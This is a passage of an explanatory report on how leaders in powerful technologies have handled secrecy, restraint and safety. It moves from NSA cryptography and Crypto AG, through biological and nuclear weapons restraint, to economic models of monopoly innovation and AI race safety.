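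IBM could not remove this unevenness, so it set a limit. No output difference could come from more than 8 of the 32 pairs, which meant that each table on the attacker's path cut the chance of success by at least three quarters. Other rules forced the path through an average of at least 1.6 tables a round, or about 19 over twelve rounds. The chance of guessing correctly through all of them is at most about one in 275 billion.

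In practice the attack is harder still. As developed in public by the Israeli researchers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, it requires the target's machine to encrypt about 2⁴⁷ messages chosen by the attacker, or more than 100 trillion. There are more possible keys, 2⁵⁶, but an attacker can try those on their own computer. Coppersmith reasonably calls the attack infeasible.

After discussions with the NSA, the designers of DES kept the reasons for their design secret. Coppersmith, one of the designers, explains that publishing them would have revealed a powerful attack and weakened "the competitive advantage the United States enjoyed over other countries" in cryptography. He had an interest in defending his own work, but Biham and Shamir independently found that most changes to DES's tables made it much weaker against their attack.

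The secrecy left people who used other ciphers vulnerable. In the 1980s the Japanese telephone company NTT designed a cipher called FEAL, and academics used these ideas to break versions of it in 1988 and 1990. NTT's engineers could have guarded against the attack if they had known about it. But a foreign cipher with a weakness only the NSA understood gave the agency an advantage.

The length of the DES key is harder to defend. According to an internal NSA history released decades later, the agency wanted 48 bits, IBM wanted 64, and they settled on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of keys to try, so finding a 56-bit key takes 1/256 as much work as finding a 64-bit one. In 1977 Diffie and Hellman estimated that a $20 million machine could find a key in about a day. Few organisations other than the NSA could have afforded one.

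The combination of strong tables and a short key would have suited an agency that wanted to protect American businesses from everyone except itself. This is an inference from the design and the bargaining, and doesn't prove that the NSA ever built a machine to search for keys. Such a compromise lasts only while computing is too expensive for others to search for the key. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American civil-liberties group, found a DES key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000.

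By then the Japanese researcher Mitsuru Matsui had found another attack, linear cryptanalysis, which needed about 2⁴³ messages. He demonstrated it in 1994. The designers had not protected DES against it nearly as well, perhaps because they did not know about it. The government chose DES's replacement, the Advanced Encryption Standard, through an open competition in which experts from many countries attacked one another's designs.

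### Crypto AG

The Swiss company Crypto AG sold cipher machines to governments that did not make their own. DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (2020) describes a secret 1970 agreement between the CIA and its West German counterpart, the BND, to own the company jointly. The agencies' advantage depended less on mathematics than on customers not knowing who owned the company. Some customers received machines with weakened ciphers, so the agencies could read their messages easily.

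The operation lasted for decades and produced a great deal of intelligence. Miller (2020), in *‘The intelligence coup of the century’*, draws on an internal CIA history to report that in the 1980s roughly 40 per cent of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded came from the machines, which the customers had paid for. During Iran's war with Iraq, the Americans could read 80 to 90 per cent of the Iranian traffic they intercepted from the machines. They also followed Egypt's messages during the 1978 Camp David peace talks and passed information about Argentina to Britain during the 1982 Falklands War.

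The biggest targets, the Soviet Union and China, relied on their own cipher technology instead of buying Crypto AG's machines, according to The Diplomat's *What the Tale of Crypto AG Reveals* (2020). The agencies therefore learned about these rivals only indirectly, through other countries that used the machines. Some customers were allies, and selling a friendly government a weak cipher exposes its messages to anyone else who finds the weakness.

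Using the intelligence also put the secret at risk. After a bomb killed American soldiers at a Berlin nightclub in 1986, President Reagan described the evidence against Libya so precisely that other customers could suspect the Americans were reading Libyan messages. In 1992 Iran arrested Hans Bühler, a Crypto AG salesman who knew nothing about the arrangement, and held him for nine months. Fearing exposure, the BND soon sold its share to the CIA, which kept the company until 2018. Yet Iran resumed buying the machines almost at once. A customer's suspicions did not necessarily end the lead, but the agencies could not predict when they would.

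### Did Britain pass on insecure Enigma machines?

According to a popular story, after 1945 Britain sold or gave captured German Enigma machines to former colonies and other countries, which did not know that British codebreakers had solved Enigma during the war. Britain kept that secret until the 1970s.

There is little evidence that Britain sold Enigma machines to third world countries. ScienceBlogs' *Did the British sell Enigmas to third world countries?* found no source that named the countries, the models or the dates. It identified only about 30 machines that reached Israel after the war and one that came from Argentina. A large programme should have left more machines in museums and private collections, although owners may have thrown their machines away.

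Britain could have read some of the traffic, because GCHQ kept 50 of its wartime codebreaking machines, known as Bombes, until 1959, according to War History Online's *Code-Breaking Machines Were Not Destroyed After WWII As Previously Believed*. But it kept them in reserve, and RUSI's *Poland’s Decisive Role in Cracking Enigma and Transforming the UK’s SIGINT Operations* concludes that they had no intelligence value after Germany's defeat. The story is possible but unproven, and Crypto AG is much better evidence of how agencies behave.

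### Dual_EC and EternalBlue

Encryption software needs random numbers to make its keys, and anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. In 2006 the US government published a standard for generating random numbers. The NSA had promoted one of the standard's methods, Dual_EC, which depended on two fixed values. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever chose those values could have kept a secret number that let them predict the output.

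Nobody outside the NSA has proved that it kept such a number. But documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, led newspapers to report in 2013 that the agency had deliberately weakened the standard. The government then advised people to stop using Dual_EC and withdrew it in 2014.

The American company Juniper used Dual_EC in equipment that protected company and government networks. In 2012 intruders secretly replaced one of the fixed values in Juniper's software with their own, which would have allowed them to read the traffic. They did not need to steal the NSA's secret number, if there was one, because the design let them substitute their own value. Juniper discovered the change only in 2015.

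EternalBlue was an NSA tool for breaking into computers through a flaw in Microsoft Windows. The agency reportedly used it for more than five years and warned Microsoft only after learning that somebody had stolen it. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool a month later, and in May attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked computers and demanded payment. Many organisations had not yet installed the fix. English hospitals cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry, and Russian military intelligence for a second attack in June that also used EternalBlue.

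The NSA had lost part of its advantage before the Shadow Brokers appeared. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese hacking group had been using other NSA tools since March 2016, at least a year before the leak. Symantec suspected that the group had copied the tools after seeing the NSA use them in an attack.

### A lead that ends unseen

An agency with a secret lead in cryptography may not know when the lead ends, because a rival government that discovers how to break a cipher can keep quiet and has no need to test it in the open. By contrast, the United States knew within weeks that its atomic monopoly was over, because the Soviet test released radioactive dust. GCHQ learned that others had found public-key cryptography because academics published it. If Soviet mathematicians had found it in 1975, GCHQ might never have known. For the same reason, the fifteen or so years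 between IBM's learning of differential cryptanalysis and its publication are only an upper limit on how long the Americans were the only ones who knew of it.

The holder of a secret flaw can estimate how likely others are to find it. In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, put the chance at about 6 per cent a year for the secret flaws they studied. Trey Herr and colleagues, using different data, estimated 15 to 20 per cent in the same year. If the risk stays constant, the chance that somebody else finds a flaw within five years is about one in four under the lower estimate and 56 to 67 per cent under the higher one. The estimates therefore support quite different policies, and neither includes the risk of theft, which is how the NSA lost EternalBlue.

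The agency's own experience is a poor guide to when it should give up a secret. It sees the messages it reads each day, but if a rival quietly starts using the same weakness, the agency may not notice the harm. It can then believe it still has a lead that ended last year.

### The argument over secrecy

The agencies argue that intelligence protects people too. An intercepted message can expose a terrorist plot or a secret weapons programme, and the method stops working once the target repairs its ciphers or software. Other governments would not publish their own discoveries in return. In explaining its policy in 2017, the US government cited "the need to preserve some select capability for action against extremely capable actors", as quoted in University of Hawaii–West Oahu's *The New Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process Charter*. Software also has many flaws, so repairing one may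 do little to keep out a determined attacker.

Critics reply that the agency gets the intelligence while other people bear most of the risk. Hospitals had no say in the decision to leave the Windows flaw open. Governments, companies and citizens now use much of the same software, so an agency can seldom leave a foreign target exposed without also exposing its own country. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the benefits are as large as the agency claims.

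The case for secrecy is stronger when an agency can first protect its own public. Withholding differential cryptanalysis did little harm to users of DES, because the cipher already resisted it. Keeping the Windows flaw secret was much more dangerous, because millions of computers had no protection and anyone who stole the tool for exploiting it could use it at once.

### American rules on disclosing flaws

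Several U.S. agencies decide together whether to report newly discovered software flaws or keep them secret, through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. The published rules date from November 2017, six months after the WannaCry ransomware attack. The Washington Times (2017) linked their release to concern about the stolen hacking tools. The White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* gives priority to the public's interest in cybersecurity but allows agencies to keep flaws secret for intelligence, military and police work. The government reviews decisions to keep flaws secret every year.

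The first official figures became public in early 2025. ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, from the office that oversees the intelligence agencies, counts 39 flaws disclosed in the 2023 financial year. The government had first considered ten of them in earlier years. The office did not know how many of the 39 had been fixed. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* points out that the government did not reveal how many flaws it had kept, so outsiders cannot calculate the share it discloses.

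US policy in 2026 has moved towards both disclosure and attack. In its March national cyber strategy, the government promised to use its full range of defensive and offensive operations, according to Axios' *Trump administration drops first cybersecurity strategy of second term* (2026). In July it launched Gold Eagle, a voluntary clearinghouse in which agencies and companies find and repair software flaws together. The Treasury set it up in consultation with officials including the head of the NSA, as National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* explains. The announcement did not settle how long participants may keep a flaw to themselves, according to Mondaq's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative For Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination*.

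Software companies face more pressure to be open. In July, American and allied cyber agencies advised them not to fix flaws silently or use blanket secrecy agreements, according to Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026). Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, will cut the time between telling a company about a flaw and publishing it from 90 days to 30 by January 2028. One of its reasons, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026), is that several people are increasingly likely to find the same flaw now that AI models can help them look.

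The same change weakens the case for keeping flaws secret. *After the Flood* (Daniel, 2026) argues that the federal process for retaining them must change because so many more are being discovered. The process's yearly review made more sense when an agency could expect a flaw to stay secret for several years.

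## When has a leader used its position for restraint and safety?

The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, and it cut its nuclear stockpile in half as the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1974 the leading genetic engineers paused some of their experiments until they could agree on safety rules. Leaders in a powerful technology have sometimes held back, then, but rarely without pressure from others, and much of what they gave up had already lost its value to them.

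### Biological weapons

By 1969 the US Army had been developing biological weapons for about 25 years. Scientists at Fort Detrick in Maryland had made weapons from the germs that cause anthrax, tularaemia and other diseases, and a plant at Pine Bluff in Arkansas could grow them in bulk. In secret trials over the Pacific in the 1960s, aircraft released live germs upwind of barges carrying caged monkeys.

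On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would stop developing and producing biological weapons, destroy its stocks, and continue only defensive research. In February 1970 he extended the ban to toxins, the poisons that living things make.

Nixon said publicly that germs were unpredictable and might cause worldwide epidemics, but he also privately thought the country did not need germ weapons because it could answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons. Defence planners may also have feared that poorer countries would build germ weapons as a cheap substitute for the atomic bomb. If so, the announcement was misleading, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*, because it implied that germs had little military use when the secret trials had shown that they could kill on a mass scale.

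Pressure for change came from several directions. In 1968 nerve gas from an Army test in Utah apparently killed thousands of sheep, and members of Congress then began asking about the whole programme. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson lobbied Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser. The Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* summarises a letter in which the American ambassador to the United Nations warned Kissinger that the US delegation there would be in difficulty if the policy stayed unsettled. Nixon overruled the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who wanted to keep the option of using biological weapons.

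He kept the weapons that the armed forces valued more. The United States promised not to be the first to use lethal chemical weapons, but it kept its large stocks of nerve and mustard gas and continued to use tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam.

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It bans countries from developing, making or keeping biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat, and Russia did not admit the military cause until 1992. Some former Soviet officials have said they never believed the Americans had ended their own programme.

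The American example therefore did not restrain its main rival, the Soviet Union. The United States still lost little by its restraint, because its security rested on nuclear weapons and the treaty made germ weapons illegitimate for most other countries. Inspections might have exposed the Soviet programme, though a laboratory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement on checking compliance. Its reasons included worries about its defensive research and companies' confidential information, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents.

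### The pause in genetic engineering

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, making what they called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put genes from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in rodents, and Berg postponed the experiment after another biologist, Robert Pollack, asked him what would happen if the bacteria escaped.

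In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from tumour and other animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. The signers included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had invented the most useful technique, so the request came from the people best placed to do the work. As far as anyone knows, other scientists complied.

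The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that matched the estimated danger. These ranged from good laboratory practice for low-risk experiments to airlocks and filtered air for high-risk ones. Scientists would also use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. They agreed not to do the most dangerous experiments for the time being. The National Institutes of Health, which funded much American biology, turned these ideas into detailed rules in June 1976.

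The leading scientists had several reasons to accept limits. They and their staff would be the first to fall ill if something went wrong. Most of them depended on government grants, so the funding agency could enforce the rules. Lawyers at Asilomar warned that they might face ruinous lawsuits, and many feared that Congress would write stricter laws if they did nothing. They also expected the pause to be short, and nobody needed to give up the technology. A scientist who waited would lose little as long as everyone else waited too.

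The biologists worked in competing laboratories, so their case is evidence about rivals rather than about a monopolist with a secure lead. It suggests that rivals can agree to hold back when there are few of them, they know one another and they share a source of funding.

Competition continued during the pause, and in November 1974 Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique. Once in force, the rules affected who won the race to make human insulin in bacteria. In 1978 a Harvard team had to take its work to a high-security laboratory in England, where contamination ruined the experiment. Genentech, a new company Boyer had helped found, built the gene from chemicals instead of copying it from human cells. The rules were much less strict about artificial genes, and Genentech succeeded first. In 1977 a university team in San Francisco had used a piece of bacterial DNA before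 it had final approval, and later destroyed the results and repeated the work.

The feared epidemics never came, and the National Institutes of Health began to relax its rules within a few years. Some of the original signatories, including James Watson, came to think they had exaggerated the danger. We cannot tell from the good safety record whether the rules prevented an accident or there was little to prevent. Given what biologists knew in 1974, a seven-month delay was a small sacrifice for finding out more.

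### An unsafe missile and the safety panel of 1990

Many older weapons stayed in service without the safety hardware that Sandia designed after the accidents of the 1960s. The most worrying was the SRAM-A, a short-range missile that sat aboard bombers waiting on runways for an order to take off. Its critics had warned since 1974 that an engine fire or a collision with another aircraft might scatter plutonium or cause a nuclear explosion.

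Stevens, who took part in the final campaign against the missile, describes how hard it was to get officials to listen. In February 1988 Robert Peurifoy, a Sandia vice-president, invited the council that oversaw nuclear weapons to a briefing and got no reply. Sandia's president also wrote to a senior official without result. In April 1989 Senator John Glenn happened to hear Peurifoy's briefing while in New Mexico to campaign for a colleague, and he promised to raise the matter with the Secretary of Energy.

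In spring 1990 the directors of the weapons laboratories told Congress that the warhead was unsafe for bombers on alert. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that the scientists thought a nuclear explosion very unlikely but would not rule one out. The Washington Post then revealed that the Defense Department had decided to leave the missile in place. On 8 June Dick Cheney, the Secretary of Defense, ordered it removed from the bombers on alert, and that December he made the order permanent. Stevens believes that those who pressed the case harmed their careers by doing so. He is a partisan witness, but the dates support his account of a long delay.

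Congress had meanwhile asked three physicists, led by Sidney Drell of Stanford, to review the safety of the whole stockpile. They explained in their report, the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), that during the Cold War the government had put military performance ahead of safety. Even the programme for improving old weapons had favoured building new ones. Only 52 per cent of the stockpile had the modern electrical protection, although Sandia had developed it in 1972 and it was fairly cheap. New three-dimensional computer calculations also showed that some warheads were more likely to explode by accident than designers had believed.

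The panel wanted independent "red teams" to look for faults in every weapon. In a dispute, the burden of proof would move from critics to the designers, who would have to show that the weapon was safe. The Shuttle engineers had needed the same rule. The panel also thought the government could pay for more safety work by changing its priorities, without enlarging the weapons programme.

The Soviet decline probably made these changes easier. Cheney acted seven months after the Berlin Wall opened, and Drell's panel argued that the new political situation allowed a different balance between safety and military needs. But the engineers had made the same technical case for years, and they got a decision only after a leak and pressure from Congress.

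Much of the later improvement in safety came from retiring weapons. *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, by the Los Alamos Study Group, which campaigns against nuclear weapons, credits retirements and other changes with resolving most of the panel's concerns. Safety institutions did not clearly grow stronger. A committee set up in 1989 to bring safety problems to senior officials lasted about five years before the government merged it with another committee. Stevens thought independent review became less effective just as the military threat was shrinking.

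### The cuts of September 1991

On 27 September 1991, five weeks after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H.W. Bush announced large nuclear cuts without waiting for a treaty. The United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and short-range ground-launched missiles. It would also take tactical nuclear weapons off its ships and attack submarines, and stop keeping loaded bombers on alert. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet president, announced similar steps on 5 October.

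*The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (Koch, 2018) reports that the American stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, from about 21,400 weapons to about 11,000, a larger drop than in any other period of that length. The cuts could be this fast because neither side negotiated the details. For the same reason, *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* (Corin) points out, the promises had no legal force and neither country could check whether the other had kept them.

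Bush made the decision with help from a few senior advisers. According to the National Security Archive (2016), he took up proposals that Gorbachev had made years earlier. When the Soviet Union was stronger, the United States had turned down its offers to limit nuclear weapons at sea, partly because the US Navy was far superior.

The cuts did little to weaken the United States militarily. American officials had intended many of the short-range weapons for use against a Soviet invasion through Germany, and Soviet troops were already going home. Brent Scowcroft, Bush's national security adviser, had argued since the mid-1980s for banning nuclear cruise missiles on ships, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *When the Nuke Plan Changed*. Removing the weapons also gave Gorbachev a reason to gather up his own before the Soviet Union broke apart, which was more valuable to the Americans than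 keeping the artillery shells.

In 1991, unlike in 1946, the United States had no nuclear monopoly to protect, because the Soviet Union still had more nuclear weapons than it did. The Americans had also stopped expecting an attack, and the two sides could make matching cuts, which had been impossible during the Baruch Plan talks.

### Paying to secure a rival's weapons

When the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, it left long-range nuclear weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. The new governments could barely pay the people who guarded the weapons. American officials worried less about a Soviet attack than about theft, accidents and unemployed weapons scientists.

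Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar persuaded Congress that November to let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million of its existing budget on the problem. An earlier proposal for $1 billion had failed because members feared voters would object to aid for Moscow. *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Programs* (Woolf, 2001) describes the aim as helping the former Soviet republics move, store and destroy nuclear weapons safely. American contractors cut up missiles and submarines, strengthened storage sites and paid for trains to carry warheads to safer places.

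The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013) sets out the results:

| | Number around 1994 | Removed by May 2013 | Target for 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear warheads deactivated | 13,300 | 7,616 | 9,265 |
| Land-based intercontinental missiles | 1,473 | 926 | 1,288 |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 936 | 695 | 748 |
| Missile submarines | 48 | 33 | 40 |
| Bombers | 233 | 155 | 155 |

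These figures include all the missiles and warheads in Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency. They probably overstate the programme's effect, because Russia would have scrapped some of the weapons anyway due to age or treaty requirements, and a deactivated warhead is not always dismantled. The programme's effect on security is harder to measure but may have been larger, since one stolen warhead could have caused a catastrophe.

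The Obama administration asked for $519.1 million for the Pentagon's part of this work for 2013, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance*. That was about a thousandth of the Pentagon's base budget request. By then, some of the money went to reducing other dangers, such as poor security in biological laboratories. The program looks like unusually good value for safety spending, yet the senators had struggled to get even the first $400 million.

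Nunn-Lugar depended on the Soviet collapse more than any other measure did. A confident Soviet government would not have let American contractors into its missile bases. Russia began to restrict the work once it had recovered, and it ended most of the remaining cooperation in 2014.

### The test moratorium

The United States carried out its last nuclear test explosion on 23 September 1992. Gorbachev had stopped Soviet tests a year earlier, and members of Congress who supported a test ban wanted to respond. They attached a nine-month moratorium to a spending bill that also contained money for a particle accelerator in Texas, Bush's home state. Bush disliked the moratorium but signed the bill on 2 October.

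In this case restraint and safety were partly at odds. The weapons laboratories argued that they needed tests to find faults in old warheads and to prove safer designs. As a compromise, the law allowed up to 15 more tests before October 1996, mostly for safety. President Clinton extended the moratorium in 1993 and never used the exception, even after China tested a weapon that October. The laboratories received large sums for computers and experiments to help them maintain warheads without exploding them.

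Stopping nuclear tests also suited the United States, because a worldwide ban would preserve its lead. It had carried out more than a thousand tests, against about 700 by the Soviet Union and a few dozen by China, and it had the best computers for using the results. The moratorium was still a sacrifice for the laboratories, which had built their work around testing for more than forty years.

The Biological Weapons Convention is still in force in 2026, but Nunn-Lugar's work in Russia is over, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February. The nuclear test moratorium has been in doubt since October 2025, when President Trump said he had told the Pentagon to resume testing.

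### Do leaders give up only what they value little?

A sceptic could argue that in most of these cases the leader no longer wanted what it gave up. Nixon gave up biological weapons but kept nerve gas. Bush destroyed nuclear artillery shells that no longer had targets but kept thousands of more useful warheads.

This is largely true of presidents, but less true of the organisations beneath them. The Joint Chiefs wanted biological weapons, the Air Force wanted its missile on the runway, and the laboratories wanted to continue testing. In each case, someone less attached to the technology overruled them. How much a leading country values a weapon can therefore depend on who decides.

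Restraint also depends on the threat. A country that feels safe has less use for its most dangerous weapons, so the leader's position may still have mattered even when the weapons it gave up had become less valuable. American nuclear strength made biological weapons look unnecessary in 1969, and the Soviet decline did the same for nuclear artillery in 1991. The atomic monopoly of the 1940s did not make the bomb look unnecessary, because American planners saw the bomb as their answer to the Soviet army.

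A better test is whether a leader will accept a safer version of something it still wants. Drell's panel raised such a case with the W88 warhead on the Navy's new Trident II missile. The warhead's ordinary high explosive could detonate in an impact at about 100 miles an hour, while a safer explosive could withstand more than 1,000. The warheads also sat around a rocket motor whose fuel could explode. The safer explosive held only about two thirds as much energy for its weight, so using it would have made the warheads heavier and reduced either the missile's range or the number of warheads it could carry. A factory shutdown had interrupted production, and the panel suggested using the delay to consider a redesign. The Soviet Union broke up a year later, and the Navy kept the original design.

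## Does a monopolist have good reason to invest in improvement and safety?

A monopolist that feels secure has less to gain from an invention than a newcomer, but one that fears losing its market may have more to gain. With no rival, a company loses less by waiting until a technology is safe, but it may still hardly wait at all if it bears only a small part of the harm the technology causes.

### What an invention is worth to a secure monopolist

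In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow compared how much an invention is worth to a monopolist with how much it is worth to an inventor who serves a competitive industry. Suppose people buy Q units of a product when its price is P = 100 − Q, and an invention would cut the cost of making each unit from 60 to 40.

With the old method, the monopolist does best by selling 20 units at a price of 80, for a profit of 400. With the new method, it would sell 30 units at 70 for a profit of 900, so the invention is worth 500 to it.

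In a competitive industry, firms push the price down to their cost of 60 and sell 40 units. An inventor can charge them a royalty of up to 20 a unit, or 800 in total, because at any higher royalty they would go back to the old method. The inventor had no earlier profits to lose, so the whole 800 is a gain. The monopolist would earn 900, but 400 of that replaces profit it was already earning, so it gains only 500. This is the replacement effect, and AT&T's managers seem to have reasoned in a similar way about Hickman's answering machine.

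Both are less than the 1,000 that society would gain from the invention if people could buy the product at its new cost of 40.

The gap between the monopolist and the inventor depends on the size of the invention:

| Unit cost after the invention | Gain to a secure monopolist | Gain to an inventor in a competitive industry | Inventor's gain divided by monopolist's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | 41 | 80 | 1.95 |
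| 40 | 500 | 800 | 1.60 |
| 10 | 1,625 | 2,025 | 1.25 |

The replacement effect is proportionally strongest for small improvements. Much safety work consists of small improvements, such as a better switch or one more test, so a secure monopolist may neglect safety work more than breakthroughs.

When a technology is dangerous, a monopolist's slowness to introduce inventions can help or hurt. Delaying a more powerful and riskier version of the product is cautious, whatever the monopolist's motive, but delaying a safer version leaves people exposed for longer.

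Arrow's example is about a cheaper way to make the same product. *Product Innovation Incentives* shows that his ranking can reverse for a new product that competes with the old one. In one of its models, a monopolist gains more than a newcomer would from the new product if and only if that product is of higher quality. The monopolist can set the prices of both products together, while a newcomer has to compete with a firm that can cut the price of the old one.

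### When a newcomer could take the market

Arrow assumed that nobody else could enter the monopolist's market. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery asked in 1982 what happens if a newcomer will patent the invention unless the monopolist does so first. In the example above, a newcomer with a cost of 40 could charge just under 60, take the whole market and earn almost 800. The monopolist would earn 900 with the patent and nothing without it, so it would pay up to 900 for a patent worth almost 800 to the newcomer.

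The monopolist can outbid the newcomer because the monopolist would face no competition afterwards. It could charge 70, while the newcomer would have to charge less than 60 to keep the monopolist out.

The same invention is therefore worth 500 to a monopolist that feels secure and 900 to one that feels threatened, whether or not the threat is real.

The threat from a newcomer can also encourage spending that improves nothing. Suppose the newcomer's method costs 60 a unit, the same as the monopolist's. Competition between the two would drive the price down to 60 and wipe out the monopolist's profit of 400. The monopolist would therefore pay up to 400 for the patent and leave it unused, which protects its lead but gives customers nothing.

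Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that the argument works only if nobody can resell a patent. If resale is possible, a newcomer that is better at research always wins the race. In the example, the newcomer could then sell the patent to the monopolist for between 800 and 900, so the monopoly might survive even though the monopolist lost the race.

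The date of an invention is also uncertain, and the monopolist keeps earning its 400 until someone succeeds, so it has less reason to hurry than a newcomer that earns nothing in the meantime. Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain innovation and the persistence of monopoly*, concluded that the established firm would win the patent "less often than not", at least for large inventions.

A firm that is only slightly ahead can also face no threat from its rival. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* points out that in models with no uncertainty, including Gilbert and Newbery's, the leader can behave like a monopolist however small its advantage. The rival does not try to compete because it knows the leader could always speed up and win. But if the rival can jump ahead through a lucky discovery or secret effort, the leader has to keep up its own research.

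### Large firms and the inverted U

Joseph Schumpeter, an Austrian-born economist, argued in 1942 that large firms with some market power drive much technical progress. Their profits pay for laboratories, and the hope of a temporary monopoly makes a risky project worth trying. Arrow accepted part of this. A large company with many small projects can absorb the failures, as an insurer absorbs claims, while a small firm may not survive one. But Schumpeter's argument better explains how a monopolist can afford research than why one with nothing to fear would want to do it.

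In 2005 Philippe Aghion and four co-authors tested the relationship between competition and innovation using data on British companies from 1973 to 1994. They measured competition by how thin an industry's profit margins were, and innovation by its patents, giving more weight to those cited often. Innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell, forming an inverted U on a graph.

They attributed the initial rise in innovation to firms of roughly equal ability, which innovate more to escape one another when competition gets tougher. They attributed the later fall to industries where one firm is behind, because tougher competition shrinks the profit that firm could hope for after catching up. In their basic model, the leader does no research because a follower copies its previous technology as soon as it advances, so it can never get more than one step ahead.

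Later work has weakened the finding. Juan Correa reported in 2012 that, in the same data, more competition went with more innovation until the early 1980s, about when the United States set up a specialised patent court, but had no clear effect after that. In 2013 Aamir Hashmi found a mildly negative relationship between competition and innovation in American data. These studies compare industries with more or less competition, and few of those industries were close to a complete monopoly. They also count patents, which are a poor measure of safety.

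### Safety as a kind of quality

Customers will pay for some kinds of safety, as they do for other kinds of quality. Michael Spence showed in 1975 that a monopolist may still provide the wrong level of quality, because it chooses that level to suit the marginal buyer, who only just thinks the product is worth its price.

Suppose a monopolist has 100 customers and could add a safety feature that costs 10 a unit. On average they would pay 15 more for it, but the marginal buyer would pay only 6 more. If the company adds the feature and raises the price by 6, it keeps everyone and loses 4 on each sale. If it raises the price further, it starts to lose customers. It may well leave the feature out, even though the feature would cost a total of 1,000 and be worth a total of 1,500 to the customers.

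A monopolist may instead provide more safety than its customers want on average, if the people who are almost put off by the price are also the most nervous about accidents. Spence also thought that a rule like AT&T's, which allows a set return on investment, could help where quality depends on equipment.

None of this protects people who are not customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of an AI system that makes sexual images of people without their consent. The price of the product does not reflect the harm to the victims. A second company would not solve the problem, since it would also sell to the users rather than the victims.

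Even so, a monopolist has a stronger financial reason than a competing company to prevent a disaster that would ruin the whole industry. The monopolist would bear all of the industry's loss, whereas each of three equal competitors would bear a third. Neither has a financial reason to consider the losses of people outside the industry.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, work out when a monopolist would release a risky AI system at the time that is best for society. The company can release it now and find out whether it is safe, or first run tests that give imperfect answers. Its timing is right if and only if

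harm to others ÷ harm the company pays for = benefit to customers ÷ the company's profit

The company and society prefer the same release date when the company's share of the harm equals its share of the benefit. In Arrow's example, the monopolist with the old method earns 400, and its customers gain 200 more than they pay. The monopolist receives two thirds of the total benefit, so it would have to pay for two thirds of the harm. If it paid for only a fifth, it would tend to release too early. If it paid for all of it, it would be too cautious, because it would still receive only part of the benefit.

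### Why the lone team in the race model is perfectly safe

In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, as restated in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), each team has a capability x and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows the team down, so its performance is x − s. The team with the highest performance wins and builds the technology, which works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

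A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team wins safely, the losing team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the laggard must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is also what it can then expect to get. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). It prefers to lose as long as s is no greater than Δ/e, so the leader chooses

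s = Δ/e, or s = 1 if Δ is at least as large as e.

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6, safety is 0.5 and the technology has an even chance of causing a disaster. At the same level of enmity, a lead of 0.6 or more brings full safety.

A lone team wins whatever it does. Its expected payoff equals its safety level, s, so it chooses s = 1 and there is no disaster. But this follows directly from the payoffs. The only drawback of safety is a lower chance of winning, and the team wants only a safe win. It has no customers to serve, no budget to defend and no military enemy.

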